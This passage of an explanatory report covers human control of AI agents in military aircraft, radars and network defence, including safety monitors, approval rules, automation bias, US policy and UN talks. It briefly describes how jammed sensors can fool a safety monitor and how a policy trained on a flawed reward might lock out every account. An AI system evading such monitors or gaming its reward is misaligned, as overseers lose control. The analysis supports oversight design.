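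Even a well-timed return can confuse a policy, as happened with the small interceptor whose clock kept running while the pilot had control.

The arrangement depends on the safety system being easier to check than the policy. Engineers can work through a height formula and test it at its extremes, which they can't do for a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters. The X-62A's safety trips also date from the late 1990s, and the team didn't change them when it installed the AI agents, though it changed a great deal of other flight-critical software.

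Gray says every AI test on the aircraft has counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. But he also calls the agents "completely unproven robots". The low risk is evidence that the protection around the agents works, but it is little indication of how safe they would be without it.

### Rules for the fight and thresholds before it

The X-62A dogfights also had "knock-it-off" criteria, which are conditions for breaking off a practice fight. According to Shield AI, two of them were a minimum height of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet.

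An aircraft that passes 10,000 feet in the 30-degree dive described above is still roughly 20 seconds from the ground, but two aircraft 1,000 feet apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour would meet in 0.6 seconds. A safety pilot could do little in that time, so the test team has to guard against collision mostly beforehand, by planning the approach and starting with less risky manoeuvres.

Before flight, an agent also had to meet Shield AI's thresholds: a kill rate of at least 90% in attack and a death rate of no more than 10% in defence. The company measured how smoothly the agent moved the controls, how efficiently it used hard turns and how accurately it aimed the gun. A developer can run enough simulated matches to measure kill and death rates very precisely, but only against the opponents in its own league.

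The thresholds were also set for a test flight with simulated weapons. An agent that loses its aircraft in 9% of its defensive matches would pass. That rate may be fine for an experiment, but in a war it would mean losing many aircraft.

### What the limits do not protect against

Flight limits protect against dangers that engineers can define with a few measurements, such as hitting the ground, losing control or turning so hard that the airframe breaks. An aircraft can stay within all these limits and still fly into an ambush, waste its missiles or attack a friendly aircraft.

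A deceived sensor can defeat the monitor as well as the policy. If a jammer makes another aircraft appear two miles farther away than it is, a monitor that uses the same radar will calculate that the separation is safe. A second sensor of a different kind helps, as long as the enemy can't deceive both.

An opponent may also be able to exploit the limits. A recovery that always levels the wings and climbs is easy to predict, so a pilot who could trigger it in an enemy aircraft would know where that aircraft was about to go. This hardly matters in peacetime tests, but in a war commanders would have to decide how much risk of a crash to accept in return for freer manoeuvring.

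### Limits on network defenders and radars

A network defender can have similar protection. The simplest kind removes forbidden actions from the list the policy chooses from. A hospital might forbid the policy from shutting down its patient-records server, or cap the number of accounts it can lock in an hour. The cap would stop a policy trained with a badly designed reward from locking everyone out. But an intruder who learned that the policy could not shut down the records server would have a good reason to hide there.

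A second protection is to require a person's approval before disruptive steps, such as isolating a server. A third is *rollback*, which undoes a change if it causes trouble or if nobody confirms it within a set time. Rollback suits a firewall rule, which a program can delete. Rollback can't recover stolen data or lost working hours, and undoing a correct response lets the intruder back in.

Limits on a radar or jammer restrict the frequencies, power and directions of its transmissions to protect other users of the radio spectrum, including friendly forces. US counter-drone systems, for example, go through spectrum certification before use. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a Pentagon memorandum intended to speed up certification, partly with AI-driven software that coordinates and authorises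 the government's use of frequencies.

Under the same memorandum, the armed services should not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. That is sensible for unchanged equipment, but retraining a learned policy overnight may change its behaviour even though the hardware stays the same, so someone has to decide whether retraining is a material change.

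Limiting which frequencies a radar may use also makes it easier to jam. Suppose a radar has $n$ equally good frequencies, each worth 1 when clear and 0 when jammed, and a jammer can cover one at a time. At equilibrium the radar chooses each frequency with equal probability and averages $1 - 1/n$. With five frequencies it averages 0.8. If three of them are off limits it averages 0.5, and if four are it averages 0.

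### How much time a person has

Human approval is possible only if the decision can wait for it.

| Decision | Time available | What a person can realistically do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A radar's next frequency | About a thousandth of a second, at 1,000 pulses a second | Set the permitted frequencies and power beforehand |
| A fighter's next control movement | 0.02 to 0.1 seconds | Set flight limits, and take over if aboard |
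| A gunshot in a head-on pass | Under two seconds | Approve the attack before the pass begins |
| A missile shot beyond visual range | Usually longer, depending on the threat | Approve each shot |
| Isolating a server | Often seconds to minutes | Approve each case, if there are few |

In Saab's tests, Centaur flew the aircraft and the pilot took the simulated missile shots. Speed is a strong argument for letting a policy fly the aircraft, but a weaker one for letting it choose what to attack.

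In network defence, the number of approval requests may be a bigger problem than speed. If an analyst had to approve each attempt to use Remove by the defender that won CAGE Challenge 2, only about one request in 215 would be useful. The analyst would probably soon approve or reject them without looking. A designer would have to penalise pointless requests in training, or require approval only for the most harmful actions.

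### Whether people trust these agents to the right degree

Approving without looking is a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. The opposite mistake is to override a machine that is right. Trust is well calibrated if people rely on an agent when it is right and step in when it is wrong.

An analyst who trusts an agent too much can have the same overall accuracy as one who trusts it too little. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. An analyst who approves all 100 makes the right decision 90 times but catches no errors. An analyst who rejects 20, including all ten errors, also makes the right decision 90 times but rejects ten correct recommendations. To tell the two apart, researchers have to record each decision and know which recommendations were wrong, which usually means planting some errors.

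The public accounts of the X-62A fall far short of this. After test flights, Shield AI's engineers asked pilots whether they could anticipate and understand the agent's decisions. Predictability may help a pilot judge when to trust an agent, but a predictable agent can still make wrong decisions.

In May 2024 the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A while it fought a simulated threat. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the flight. Both were willing to let the agent fly with the safety trips in place, but the flight doesn't show whether they would have noticed a bad tactical decision. Gray's comments suggest that he, at least, trusted the safety trips much more than the agents.

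In its L-29 flights, DARPA tried to measure trust more directly by recording pilots' physical reactions. Such data could show when a pilot is worried, but researchers would still have to compare it with the agent's mistakes, because a pilot may be relaxed without good reason.

The evidence about military analysts is mostly testimony. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI-governance researcher, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that an "approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and act on it in time. Her warning is plausible and consistent with the CAGE figure, but neither measures how often analysts approve wrong recommendations.

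### What US policy requires

The main US policy on who decides to use force is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it allows weapons that choose their own targets if they meet its conditions.

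The text may soon change, or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but on 16 September Military Times was still citing the 2023 version as the policy.

Under the 2023 definitions, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not.

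These definitions leave a learned policy a lot of freedom. A semi-autonomous weapon may track targets, prioritise them and choose when to fire. If a pilot orders an uncrewed fighter to attack a particular enemy flight, a policy could do all the manoeuvring and fire the weapons, and the aircraft would still count as semi-autonomous.

Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before they enter service. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this requirement in urgent cases. The table shows how the directive applies to radar jamming, network defence and air combat. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities by name, but the radar entries are less certain because they depend on what counts as a weapon system.

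| Use | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior approval? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network defender | No | No |
| Radar changing frequency to avoid jamming | Probably only as part of a weapon system | Not for changing frequency alone |
| Jammer acting against equipment | Yes, if it counts as a weapon system | No, because its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Armed uncrewed fighter attacking targets a person selected | Yes | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
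| Armed uncrewed fighter selecting its own targets | Yes | Usually |

Further exceptions cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or drones against equipment. The operator must be able to stop such a weapon before it does unacceptable damage, but may not have time if the weapon can finish an engagement in two seconds.

The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, and this exclusion probably covers test aircraft with simulated weapons. The directive therefore had little effect on how the X-62A's agents flew, but it would matter a great deal for an armed successor.

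Several of the directive's testing rules apply directly to learned policies. Weapons must work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and a win rate against scripted opponents can't show that they do. An obvious test would be to train an adversarial policy against the final version, but the directive doesn't require this or set a pass mark. Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the system quickly and that later changes haven't weakened its critical safety features. If a new algorithm differs substantially from the approved one, the weapon needs a new senior review.

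KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office review of ten of the military's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. Four said their requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI. These answers don't show that any project broke the directive, because some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons. The office that manages education on the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

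Officials describe a larger human role for uncrewed combat aircraft than the directive requires. In 2026 a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The statement covers all of the department's AI and describes current practice, which a later commander could change without breaking the directive.

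The same report describes a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, that plans for systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, whereas at present a human starts it.

### The dispute over more autonomy

The doctrine's planners argue that faster warfare and enemy progress in AI may force the US to adopt fully autonomous systems. They concede that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and needs clear ethical guidelines, which the doctrine doesn't include.

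*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS, adds the problem of lost communications. Most drones depend on a constant link to an operator, which a jammer, a hill or distance can cut. A single strike by a small drone in Ukraine can also require three to six people. CSIS argues that waiting is also risky, because Russia is already using fully autonomous systems and learning from each engagement. But the analysis also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish, though Russia has come closest.

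A weapon can keep working after jamming cuts its link to the operator without picking its own targets. Many drones in Ukraine let AI take control for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). If a person has already chosen the target, such a weapon can be semi-autonomous under the US definition. The harder case is an uncrewed fighter that loses contact and then meets an enemy nobody selected. Someone has to decide before takeoff whether it will go home, defend itself or attack.

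CSIS supports autonomy but wants the directive extended to cover any software that can select and engage targets, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions, because people often use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. Either change would matter for air combat, where the program that chooses targets may run on a different aircraft from the one that fires.

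Critics worry that a person may be blamed for a decision that a machine effectively made. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that AI can speed up targeting so much that it is hard to establish whether a person exercised judgement before a strike. CSIS notes that NSPM-11 makes people accountable at every level of command. But an investigator still has to find out what the operator saw and how long they had to consider it.

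Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, argued at the hearing that besides a system's degree of autonomy, it matters how the system fails and whether anyone can reconstruct its decisions afterwards. Small changes in input can make statistical AI give very different outputs. PHANG-MAN is an extreme case, because tiny numerical differences could change the outcome of its fights. To reconstruct such a fight, investigators would need the exact software, the sensor data and perhaps the same type of processor.

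US Senator Gallego (2026) objected to the haste. In a letter to the defence secretary, he asked what would reduce the risks if the new directive shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

Other critics fear escalation. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 warns that autonomous weapons could cause miscalculation, make it easier to start a conflict and intensify one already under way. It passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In air combat, two policies trained to win could turn a close encounter between patrols into a fight before either government knew about it. None of the simulated contests tested this, because they all began with the two sides already fighting.

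### The UN decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports. After more than a decade of discussion, they now have a mandate to draft rules, but they haven't agreed that the rules will be binding.

Nearly 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on autonomous weapons quickly, according to Mother Jones. The US, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for a binding text within a year. It also wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and restrict other uses to military objectives.

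The talks concern weapons that select targets and apply force to them based on sensor data. This includes an armed fighter that chooses its own targets, but almost certainly not a program that isolates a server or changes a radar's frequency. An accord would therefore probably leave such programs to national rules or to the organisations that run them.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any of these countries can block an accord, including those building the aircraft.
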